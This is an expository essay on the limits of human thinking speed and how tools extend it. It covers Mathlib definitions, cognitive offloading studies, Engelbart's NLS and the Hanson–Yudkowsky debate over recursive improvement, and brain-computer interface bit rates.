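Here u is the entry, the vᵢ are the entries it refers to, and wᵢ is the number of times it refers to each. Basic terms have a length of one. Suppose each new definition mentions the previous one twice and nothing else. Every definition is then two symbols long, but the expanded length doubles with each layer. After ten layers the expanded length is 1,024, and after 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

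Aksenov and colleagues found that the typical expanded length of entries in Mathlib roughly doubled with each layer, down to a depth of about 300, while the typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens. One entry written in seven tokens expands to 10⁴⁸ basic terms. The longest expansion, for a theorem in algebraic geometry, reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) puts the written form of that proof at about 600 lines.

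These numbers are so large mostly because the expansion copies out a theorem every time another entry uses it. Stating each theorem once and referring back to it would take only the library itself, which is about 50 million tokens at 100 tokens an entry. For a limited mind, the more relevant comparison is between those 50 million tokens and the hundred or so in front of the reader. That is still a very large saving, and it lets mathematicians build on results whose proofs they could never hold in mind.

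The saving depends on having learned the definitions. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share, so the content is in the listener rather than the word. In one experiment they cite, a pair of people first described an abstract figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and after several rounds called it "the ice skater". The short name conveyed as much as the long description, but only to the two of them. Even for common nouns such as "penguin", a study found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, most of whom assumed that everyone shared theirs. Lean avoids this problem because every name in the library has one exact expansion.

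### Whose capacity has grown

Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, through the cards, the dials and the two pilots who read them to each other. He denies that speed bugs improve a pilot's memory. A pilot who lost the bugs would know no more speeds than before using them.

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that an object can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. For this to hold, they require that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts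 it without checking.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in 2001 that a mind can depend on an object without including it. Marks in a notebook mean something only because people agree on what they mean, whereas thoughts, in their view, have meaning without such agreement. Human memory also has features a notebook lacks. For example, people remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle.

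The dispute makes little difference to how much a person can do with a tool. On either account, Otto reaches the museum, and he has to open the notebook, find the page and read it at the same speed as anyone else. The notebook greatly increases how much information he can draw on, but not how many things he can consider at once.

### What people gain and forget

Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or an object to reduce the mental work of a task. In experiments, it usually improves performance on the task but weakens memory of the material. Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff showed both effects in 2021 by having people copy patterns on a screen. When looking back at the original took longer, people looked back less and did worse at copying, but they remembered the patterns better in a surprise test. In another experiment, people who had to look back constantly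 but knew that a test was coming remembered almost as well as the others. Much of the memory loss may therefore come from not trying to learn the material.

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who expected it to save them. In 2015, however, Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people learned a second list of words better if they had saved the first one, presumably because they could stop thinking about the first.

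An AI model can take over reasoning as well as storage. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey, the results depended heavily on which part of the work a chatbot did. Students with a chatbot based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 48% higher on practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores.

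Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar drawback among professionals in early 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The assistant saved about two minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. A programmer who hasn't learned the library will find it harder to notice when the assistant misuses it. Such gaps in knowledge would matter little if the tool were always available and always right.

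### Choosing what to write and where to look

Keeping notes takes time too. At the average typing speed, a ten-word note takes about 12 seconds to write. Someone with ten thousand such notes can't read them all for every question, so they need to know which one to look for. An index or a search program shortens the search, but only for someone who realises that a note might help and can say what it is about.

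Good instruments can also show matching values that are wrong. If a crew picks the card for the wrong weight, they will set both dials to the wrong speeds and read the same wrong speeds aloud. The card shows the weight it is for, and the crew usually posts it just below the display of the aircraft's actual weight, so a glance at both would reveal the mistake, but only if one of the pilots looks.

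Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice navigator whose tools worked perfectly. At noon, with the ship due west of the harbour, someone asked how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship sails in an hour and marked a point four hours from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw at once that the novice had answered a different question. If the ship was already one hour out, it had three hours to spare and could sail west for half of them, turning back at half past one. Sailing to the novice's mark would have taken until three, and the ship would have returned to harbour at seven.

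## Engelbart's laboratory and the attempt to build tools that improve tools

The slide rule and the speed bug each save effort on one kind of task. Around 1960, Douglas Engelbart and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed using computers to save effort on all kinds of intellectual work. Engelbart also planned to use each improved tool to build the next. If each tool had kept leading to a better one, people could have gained more and more from their tools without getting any faster themselves.

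### Getting ready to think

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record how he spent his working hours, because he could find no such study of a scientist or engineer. Licklider (1960) reports in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked for information, calculated, plotted graphs and told an assistant how to plot more. Once he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he had to spend several hours converting their results before he could see the answer, which then took a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they needed.

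If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, the speed-up under Amdahl's law would have been 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times. The actual speed-up would have been lower, because a computer needs instructions just as the assistant did. If a fifth of the preparation had been giving instructions, 32% of the work would still have passed through Licklider, limiting the speed-up to about three times. The 85% is also a rough figure from one person, who soon found that keeping records had become his main activity.

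The computers of the time could not help much with such work, mainly because it took days to get a problem ready for one. Licklider imagines a commander who wants a computer's advice during a battle. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. A faster machine would have saved less than six minutes. Licklider wanted people to work with the computer directly, and because a large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, he proposed that many users share it.

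In this partnership, people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. He guessed that the partnership would last 15 years before then, but allowed that it might be 10 or 500.

### The person and the tools as one system

In his 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart observes that people understand things only in small steps but still solve very large problems, because their culture has given them ways to divide a problem into manageable steps. He classes these aids as artefacts, language, methods and training. He calls a trained person together with the artefacts, language and methods the H-LAM/T system (Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained). He therefore proposes to improve this system,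 rather than widen the limited channels through which people sense the world and act on it.

Writing a memo, for example, involves planning it, working out the content, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. A writer can do the first three steps in their head for a short memo but needs pencil and paper for a long one. They also need what Engelbart calls an executive capability, which selects the right process at the right moment. It draws on habit, intuition and learned methods, and in his example it belongs to the person.

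Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" provided it did not mean raising anyone's native intelligence. The whole system would be more intelligent, much as Hutchins later said that the cockpit as a whole remembers its speeds. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) counts as improvements faster solutions, better solutions, and solutions to problems that people could not previously solve. A speed-up figure such as Licklider's 6.7 measures only the first.

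Engelbart's best example is an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that can read a line of its special print and type the line again. A writer could put down thoughts in any order, then quickly assemble a new draft from pieces of the old one. This would save some typing, but Engelbart expected the larger gain to come from changes in how people worked. Someone who could easily reorganise their notes might keep more elaborate ones, and then attempt arguments that had been too complicated to manage. A small improvement at the bottom of a hierarchy of skills could thus change the skills above it.

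### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart suspected that the means people have for writing and rearranging symbols affect both their language and how well they can think. He would have preferred to test this by improving those means, but making them worse was simpler, so he fastened a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

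| Writing tool | Seconds | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 | 7.9 |
| Pencil | 20 | 2.8 |
| Pencil and brick, large letters | 42 | 1.3 |
| Pencil and brick, normal letters | 65 | 0.8 |

Writing with a pencil tied to a brick took more than three times as long as writing with an ordinary pencil, and writing a sentence twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had anything easier to write with. He thought that governments and merchants would have kept different records, fewer people would have worked out long arguments, and the symbols would have needed less movement to write. Roach (2024), in *Writing Bricks*, quotes a later talk in which he said it was "only a matter of happenstance" that people can write as fast as they do.

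The test measured how fast someone wrote, and Engelbart conjectured the effects on thought. The test is also better evidence of how much a bad tool can hinder a writer than of how much a good one can help. Suppose a writer spends 60 seconds thinking of each sentence and 20 writing it down with a pencil, for a total of 80. The brick raises the total to 125 seconds, or by 56%. The typewriter lowers it to 67, or by 16%, and even an instant writing machine could save only 25%. Amdahl's law limits the saving to the 20 seconds spent writing, but a bad enough tool can lengthen the job without limit.

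Engelbart would answer that the writer with the typewriter doesn't go on writing the same sentences in the same way. He also described an experiment in the other direction, in which people carry a small device that finds a definition in less than three seconds, and asked how their vocabulary, schools and organisations would change. Most adults in rich countries now own such a device, but so much else changed along with it that it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from quicker lookups.

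### Bootstrapping

Engelbart began receiving money for his own laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California in 1963. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he wanted to set up "outposts" where skilled people would try out future ways of working. He proposed to begin with the work of people who design tools and introduce them to others, because better tools might help toolmakers produce still better ones. Engelbart called this bootstrapping. The Computer History Museum says that he applied the idea to the methods of organisations as well as to computers, and that the laboratory had 50 people at its peak.

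The laboratory's main product was the oN-Line System, or NLS, which people used to write, rearrange and share documents on a screen. Each document was an outline in which every paragraph had an address. The online edition of Engelbart's 1963 paper still has these addresses, and his definition of artefacts is paragraph 3a5a. A link could lead to a particular paragraph in another document, and a reader could choose to see only the upper levels of the outline.

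In *The Mouse and the Desktop*, a set of interviews, Engelbart recalls that users working on a screen needed a way to select objects on it. His laboratory tried several pointing devices in the mid-1960s, including a light pen, a joystick and a lever worked with the knee. Practised users were fastest and most accurate with the mouse.

The other hand rested on a chord keyset, which had five keys like those of a piano. Pressing them in different combinations gives 31 chords (2⁵ − 1), enough for the 26 letters and five other characters. To delete a word, a user pressed the chords for D and W with the left hand and clicked on the word with the right. Neither hand had to go back to the keyboard until the user had a longer passage to type.

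The staff wrote their programs and reports in NLS. They also designed programming languages for building NLS, and used a program that produced compilers, which translate such languages into machine instructions. Engelbart had planned this loop, in which the staff could use each addition to the system while working on the next.

In December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS for an hour and a half to about a thousand computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco. They saw him edit text with a mouse, follow links between documents and work on a shared text with a colleague, who appeared by video from the laboratory some 30 miles away. Charles Irby, an engineer who later joined the laboratory, attended without knowing what to expect. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, he remembers being "completely blown away".

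### What spread and what did not

Much of what the audience saw is now ordinary. List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End*, written after his death in 2013, mentions linked text, several windows on one display, video conferences, shared screens and the mouse. Some of the laboratory's staff moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the early 1970s, and Apple's Macintosh brought the mouse to a mass market in 1984. The designer Bret Victor complained that praising Engelbart for such features is like crediting the inventor of writing with the pencil.

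The parts of Engelbart's system that required the most effort from users were the least widely adopted. Few people ever used a chord keyset, and most web pages have no address for each paragraph. Engelbart counted training among the four means of augmentation, so he was willing to ask people to learn difficult tools if the later benefit justified the effort.

A rough calculation shows why many people would have refused to learn the keyset. In 1980 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell put the time for moving a hand between the keyboard and the mouse at about 0.4 seconds, so the keyset saves 0.8 seconds on each round trip. If it takes ten hours to learn, the user has to avoid 45,000 round trips to recover that time, which takes about a year of work at 200 a day. Engelbart's programmers, who worked in NLS every day for years, could expect to save time overall, but someone trying their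 first computer could not be sure of using it for that long.

Standards may have mattered too. The economist Robin Hanson points out that a new technology usually appears in many designs before people settle on a few, and he counts Engelbart's tools among the designs they abandoned. Once nearly everyone types on the same keyboard, manufacturers have little reason to supply another and programmers little reason to support it. Eliezer Yudkowsky blames software development that is rushed and involves too many people. At Microsoft, 43 people had a say in the Windows Vista shutdown menu, which was unimpressive after more than a year of work. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky offers measurements, but each explanation could account for part of the result.

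### Why the laboratory did not pull ahead

In 2008 Hanson made Engelbart the test case in an argument with Yudkowsky about whether a small group could use self-improving technology to outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from that argument. Hanson says that one kind of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and that these relations can form loops. He then imagines a company, UberTool, that finds an especially good loop and keeps the improvements to itself until it can undercut almost every industry.

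Engelbart came closer to this than anyone else Hanson knew of. By 1962 he understood that computers could help people improve computers, he knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Hanson acknowledges that Engelbart never claimed the team would take over the world. But the team did not come close to displacing anyone, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the team's tools had not made it radically more productive even at improving those tools.

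Yudkowsky replied in the post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart had mistaken the visible part of intellectual work, such as moving words around a page, for most of the work. If Engelbart thought better editing would make writers 20% more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%, because the brain would still have to produce the sentences and arguments by itself. The same would hold for inventing better software, so the tools would do little to speed up the people improving them.

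A small group also depends on progress made elsewhere. If it produces only 1% of the improvements it uses, becoming 50% better at producing them speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought an advantage this small would disappear among the ordinary inefficiencies of universities and companies.

He describes the feedback with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. In Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the example is the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where k reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. For tools, suppose that a first improvement makes a team better at toolmaking by a fraction g, and that each improvement leads to another k times as large. If k is less than one, the improvements add up to roughly

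g + gk + gk² + … = g/(1 − k)

With g at 10% and k at one half, the team gains 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and its total gain never gets much beyond 20%. If k equals one, it gains another 10% in every round. Yudkowsky thought k was far below one for Engelbart's tools. In the next chapter he added that Engelbart would have failed even if he had made his own chips and electricity, because using computers to make computers does not compound strongly enough.

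Yudkowsky's tenfold overestimate is a supposition, and Licklider's record is evidence against it. If preparation took 85% of a researcher's time, removing it would be worth far more than 2%. But Licklider was analysing data, and plotting is a smaller part of writing an essay or designing a program. Yudkowsky also assumes that people with better tools go on working as before, which Engelbart denied. Reorganising their methods could gain them much more than the time saved, though it can also waste that time. Yudkowsky mentions a science-fiction writer who went back to a typewriter because he was tempted to polish his sentences endlessly on a word processor.

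Even a gain of 6.7 times would not settle the dispute in Engelbart's favour. Hanson had asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, and Yudkowsky answered that the size of the gain matters less than whether it leads to more gains. He compared the gain to that from an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. The compiler might make itself 50% faster when run on its own code, but it would be no better at finding further improvements, so a second run would achieve nothing.

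### Constant brains

This answer rests on Yudkowsky's claim that people's brains stay the same while their tools improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he uses this claim to argue that AI could progress much faster than people have, because an AI could use its discoveries to enlarge its own mind, speed it up or improve its basic algorithms.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with engineers at the chip manufacturer Intel. Chips were then doubling in power about every 18 months. He guesses that the doubling would take 19 months if the engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and 17 months if they had computers from ten years in the future. If so, their progress depended little on the speed of their computers. He admits that he has never worked at Intel and would accept correction from someone who has.

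He then imagines that the engineers are themselves programs, running on the chips they design. With ordinary engineers, the speed of computers s grows exponentially with time, or s = eᵗ in suitable units. The simulated engineers would instead accumulate thinking time, y, at a rate equal to the speed of their chips:

dy/dt = eʸ, so y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a constant, and y becomes infinite when t reaches it. The first doubling takes 18 months, and the second takes nine because the engineers now think twice as fast. The third takes four and a half, and the infinite series is over in 36 months. Physical limits would stop the process long before that. Yudkowsky calls the scenario unrealistic and uses it only to show how much it matters whether designers use faster computers or run on them. Hanson objected that it leaves out things that even simple models of economic growth include. He also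 asked how much feedback a loop needs to count as strong, and did not get a general answer.

"Constant" is a little too strong even for human brains. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, though psychologists disagree about what the rise means. The rise began long before most people had seen a computer, so computers cannot have caused most of it, and it is not evidence for Engelbart's loop. A society can also put more people to work on a problem, which a laboratory of 50 people with a shrinking budget could not.

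### Many hands and small insights

Hanson doubts that Engelbart lacked a few key ideas. He thinks that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. Even a gifted team is too small to find them all, and a team that keeps its improvements secret gets fewer insights from others.

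Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint parts of "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay in which Hanson argues that people underestimate how much they depend on one another. He writes that innovations in each part of the world rely on advances everywhere else. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and they remain far ahead. On this view, improvements compound across the economy, and the gains spread to suppliers, customers and imitators.

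Yudkowsky agreed with part of this argument. He said that a software laboratory relies on Intel for chips and on a utility for electricity, and cannot improve either. But he thought that a group of sufficiently fast or clever artificial minds could get far ahead of the rest of the world if it could do without its suppliers. Hanson saw no good reason to expect this.

A reader of Yudkowsky's original post objected that UberTool had succeeded, in the form of the whole computer industry, including the internet and search engines. The reader pointed out that nobody could lay out the two billion transistors of a new chip without using existing chips. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity as a whole is growing explosively compared with the rest of nature, and that the mouse, at least, had come into use around the world. But he described this as a broad, slow process that had merged with ordinary economic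 growth, whereas he was asking whether one project could grow very fast compared with human society.

The reader's example shows that chip designers need computers, but not that faster computers make them design proportionally faster. A surgeon needs electric light too, but doubling its brightness doesn't halve the length of an operation. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that it took more than 18 times as much research effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. The industry did improve itself, as the reader said, but it had to add people to maintain its pace even as design tools improved enormously. The likeliest reason is that each doubling was harder than the last, and the better tools did not make up for it.

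### Four explanations for one outcome

Engelbart's team had an early start, the right general ideas and tools that helped to improve themselves. The team's history shows that these advantages are not enough for a small group to get ahead of the rest of the world. At least four things could have been missing: faster minds, more people, control over suppliers, and wider use of the tools.

Poor adoption cannot be the whole explanation, because the laboratory used its own tools every day. If the tools' benefits had compounded strongly, the staff should have noticed even without outside users. Outside users could still have helped by paying for the work and finding the many small improvements that Hanson describes.

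Xerox's research centre offers a partial test of whether a lack of money and a dependence on suppliers held Engelbart back. It had a larger budget, several of his former colleagues and, from 1973, a personal computer of its own design, the Alto. It invented a great deal but did not leave the rest of the industry behind, and other companies made most of the money from its ideas. The test is only partial because the centre still bought its chips from outside, so it did not control its whole supply chain either.

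The case is least useful for telling whether slow minds or small teams limited progress. Suppose Engelbart's laboratory had completed a new generation of tools every two years for ten years. If each generation had made the staff another 10% more productive, they would have been 61% more productive by the end. If the gains had instead halved each time, the total gain would have been about 21%. Fifty people would have done the work of 80 in the first case and of 60 in the second. With a thousand times as many people working on computers elsewhere, outsiders would hardly have noticed the difference.

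Learning which of these happened would require a record of how long the staff took to build comparable features with successive versions of NLS, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky cites one. Fading gains could also have more than one cause. The staff might have slowed down because they thought no faster than before, or because they had already made the easy improvements.

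## Brain-computer interfaces and the attempt to widen the channel

Engelbart accepted the narrow channels between people and the world, and tried to reorganise work around them. A brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain to control a machine or sends signals into the brain, might widen the channels themselves. If people are slow because their hands and mouths are slow, such a device could help them get more from every tool they direct.

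### Musk's bandwidth problem

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. Zheng and Meister quote his reason: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Musk wants people to be able to keep up with AI. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he says that for an AI communicating at terabits per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He expected implants to reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years. Earlier that year, Fortune (2024) reported his more modest goal of letting someone like the physicist Stephen Hawking communicate "faster than a speed typist or auctioneer".

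Musk also estimates that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens. This treats a token as one bit, though a token of English usually carries several. The estimate is still about right for speech. In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues found that students spoke about 16,000 words a day, which is 0.9 bits per second by the convention used for the typist. The average is so low mainly because people are silent for most of the day, which a faster channel would not change.

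Musk describes conversation as compression, in which a speaker reduces a concept to a few syllables and the listener tries to rebuild it. An implant might send the concept uncompressed, though Musk grants that having to compress a thought may help people find what matters in it.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, so he could just as well use a telephone. They explain that people feel faster than that because ten bits are enough to choose one of about a thousand possible thoughts or actions in the next second, and since any of them is available, people feel as if they could have them all at once. The disagreement is about whether speech lags behind thoughts that are already formed, or whether people are still forming their thoughts as they speak.

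### How an implant produces a word or a cursor movement

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a 45-year-old man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. His speech is very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech, and he uses the interface by trying to speak.

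1. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each English phoneme, a speech sound such as the k in "cat".
3. A language model combines these estimates with information about which words tend to follow one another, and finds the likeliest sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.
4. The words appear on a screen, where the man can correct them. A synthesiser can also read them out in a voice like the one he had before his illness.

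Most speech implants first decode phonemes and then assemble them into sentences, according to *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, which proposes a single network for the whole process.

To move a cursor, the man imagines moving his hand. He first imagines moving it towards targets on the screen, so that the software can learn which patterns of activity go with which direction. A simple decoder gives each electrode one weight for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement, multiplies the electrode's activity by each weight, and adds up the results separately for the two kinds of movement.

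Researchers often measure cursor control with a grid in which one square lights up at a time. If the user makes C correct and E wrong selections in time t on a grid of N squares, the bit rate is

B = (C − E) log₂(N − 1)/t

The formula counts one square as a delete key, which leaves N − 1 to choose from. It subtracts errors from correct selections because the user would need an extra selection to undo each error. With 36 squares, 40 correct selections and four errors in a minute, the rate is (40 − 4) × log₂(35)/60, or about 3.1 bits per second.

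### Signals, brain states and confirmed choices

Jiang distinguishes three quantities that people often call bandwidth: the signals a device records, the brain states that software can decode from them, and the choices that a user makes and confirms. These can differ greatly, as they do for the man with ALS. At a typical 30,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample, his 256 electrodes would record about 123 million bits per second. English has some 40 phonemes, so identifying a new one every 80 milliseconds would convey at most 67 bits per second. He actually communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, or 4.7 bits per second.

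Software can also decode states the user does not want to express. Jiang lists fatigue, emotions, movements the user prepares and then cancels, and words that come to mind while the user is choosing another. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralysed people only imagined saying. They also detected some inner speech they had not asked for, such as numbers people counted silently. To protect private thoughts, they tested a decoder that started only when the user imagined a password. A device that displayed every decodable word would produce more text, but the user would not have decided to say the extra words.

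The language model makes confirmation more important, because its mistakes are usually real words in a plausible order. The man rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct", and only he could have known which part was wrong.

### How fast implants and headsets are

| Year | What the person did | Speed | Errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
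| 2021 | Imagined handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 6% of characters | 1.5 |
| 2023 | Tried to speak (Stanford) | 62 words a minute | 24% of words | 5.2 |
| 2023 | Tried to speak (San Francisco) | 78 words a minute | 25% of words | 6.5 |
| 2026 | Talked at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 words a minute | 8% of sentences | 4.7 |
| 2026 | Tried to speak (Neuralink) | 75 words a minute | 6% of words | 6.3 |

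The figures in the last column are somewhat too high because they are not corrected for errors. Even so, all of them are below the typist's ten bits per second and at most half the 13 bits per second for narrated English.

Accuracy has improved much more than speed since 2023. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review from 2026, reports that the Stanford system got 9% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 24% wrong with 125,000 words. Card's team used the larger vocabulary, but their headline figures of over 99% accuracy and 56 words a minute come from different conditions. When the man copied sentences from a screen and tried to speak aloud, accuracy exceeded 99% at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, speed rose to 50 words a minute and accuracy fell to 96.5%.

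Neuralink's result, announced in October 2026, comes from one person with ALS in their first week of using the implant, and the company did not state the task, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, adds that Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute could be an average or a peak. A month earlier, Paradromics, Matt Angle's company, announced that its first user had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by telephone. This matters for the dispute over bandwidth because she had to think of what to say, which copying a sentence doesn't require.

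The man in the study by Card and colleagues controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits per second. In October 2026, Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 and said that this was better than most people without disabilities achieve. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, warns that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting. Grid size alone can change the score substantially. On a grid of 900 squares, 11.32 bits per second would mean about 69 correct selections a minute, while the same pace on a grid of 36 squares would score only 5.9. A computer chooses the target in both cases, so the record measures how quickly a user can respond and leaves out the time needed to decide what they want.

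Neuralink has also demonstrated a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the square the software predicts the user wants. This eliminates cursor travel time, which is an advantage over a mouse, but the user still has to find the target and decide to select it.

Devices outside the skull are much slower. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested 48 people without disabilities. They used a later version of Fitts's measure and divided the difficulty of each movement by the time it took:

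Throughput = log₂(d/w + 1)/t

Here d is again the distance to the target, but w is the width of the region where the person's clicks fall, which the researchers set at 4.133 times the standard deviation of the clicks. If d is 15 centimetres, w is one centimetre and each movement takes 0.8 seconds, the throughput is (log₂ 16)/0.8, or five bits per second.

With a mouse, people averaged 6.03 bits per second when moving between two targets and 5.17 when the targets formed a circle. With the headset, they averaged 0.35 and 0.43. They had years of practice with a mouse and about an hour of training with the headset, so the gap would probably narrow with use. The headset is also only partly a brain interface, because it relies mostly on signals from muscles and eyes, and users click by clenching their jaws. Pino's team cites results of about 0.1 to 0.8 bits per second from other non-invasive devices.

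Researchers have also tested a more powerful non-invasive method on healthy people. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that volunteers typed memorised sentences while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. An AI model reconstructed the sentences from these measurements, getting 29% of characters wrong on average. Because the volunteers were typing, the method could not have shown that their brains were faster than their fingers.

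### Predicted words

Language models can make even a slow interface more useful. The P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns. When the character the user is watching lights up, electrodes on the scalp pick up a response about 300 milliseconds later. A single response is hard to distinguish from noise, so the flashing continues until the software can identify the character reliably enough. At eight flashes a second, one pass through the six rows and six columns takes 1.5 seconds.

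*Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* (Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 78 healthy volunteers to simulate a speller that replaces up to six unlikely characters with whole words. Word suggestions raised typing speed by up to about 45% with a classifier trained on the user's own brain signals, and by up to 75% with one trained on other people's. Several language models came within 5% of a hypothetical one that always predicts the right word, so better prediction can add little more to this design. The remaining delay comes mostly from reading the brain signals.

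The characters that a model fills in carry little information, because a model can fill in only what it can predict. Suppose someone has typed "see you tom" and the software gives "tomorrow" a probability of 90%. Accepting the suggestion adds five letters and a space, but only about 0.15 bits of information (log₂(1/0.9)).

Prediction still saves time, because the user doesn't have to spell out what the software can guess. For example, a person who makes selections at one bit per second needs 4.7 seconds per letter if the interface treats all 26 letters as equally likely. With ideal prediction, each character requires about one bit, so it takes about one second. The person writes nearly five times as fast while still selecting at one bit per second. Any further increase in writing speed would have to come from faster selection.

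The gap between the characters produced and the choices the user makes is widest when a model drafts whole passages. If a user accepts a 100-word reply that they were equally likely to reject, the text grows by about 500 characters, but the user has supplied only one bit of information. Words per minute would then mostly measure the model's speed.

### Why the gains might flatten

Jiang argues that better interfaces will bring large gains at first, because they bypass damaged nerves, spare the user the effort of moving and make fewer errors. After that, the limit will increasingly be how fast the user can form an intention and confirm that the device has understood it. More electrodes are still worth having, because the few bits a user wants to express are spread across many noisy neurons, and a device may have to record from many of them to recover those bits reliably.

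The home records of the man with ALS fit this argument. He produced 1.96 million words in about 3,800 hours of use. At 56 words a minute, that took about 580 hours, or 15% of the time. He spent the rest using the cursor, listening, thinking or doing something else. An implant that let him speak instantly would have saved him at most those 580 hours, unless he had used it to say more.

Checking the decoder's output would also limit speed. His average sentence had about 11 words, which take 12 seconds to say at his usual speed and nearly three seconds to read at 238 words a minute. Even if speaking took no time, he could confirm only 238 words a minute by reading, or about 20 bits per second. A user who trusted the decoder could skip the reading, just as most people talk without checking a transcript. So this limit depends on how often the decoder is wrong and how much a mistake would matter.

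Jiang gives no figure for where the gains should level off, and leaves open the possibility that thought runs faster than existing measurements show, because those measurements come from people using their natural bodies. In 1990 Rodney Korba estimated that inner speech runs at the equivalent of more than 4,000 words a minute. Korba asked people to solve problems silently and then write out in full what they had been thinking. The estimate counts the words they needed to explain a thought afterwards, and most of those words may never have passed through their minds. If so, a decoder would have no sentence to read, and someone would still have to put the thought into words.

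The implants tested so far are all slower than ordinary speech, so their results cannot show whether a faster stream exists.

### Sending signals in

A faster speaker also needs a listener who can keep up. Musk says other people would need implants too, because otherwise they could not absorb the signals fast enough. He listens to podcasts at up to twice their normal speed. Twice a narrator's pace is 320 words a minute, slightly above the rate at which Carver found people understand the most per minute. To communicate ten or a hundred times faster than normal, as Musk hopes, people would need a way past that limit.

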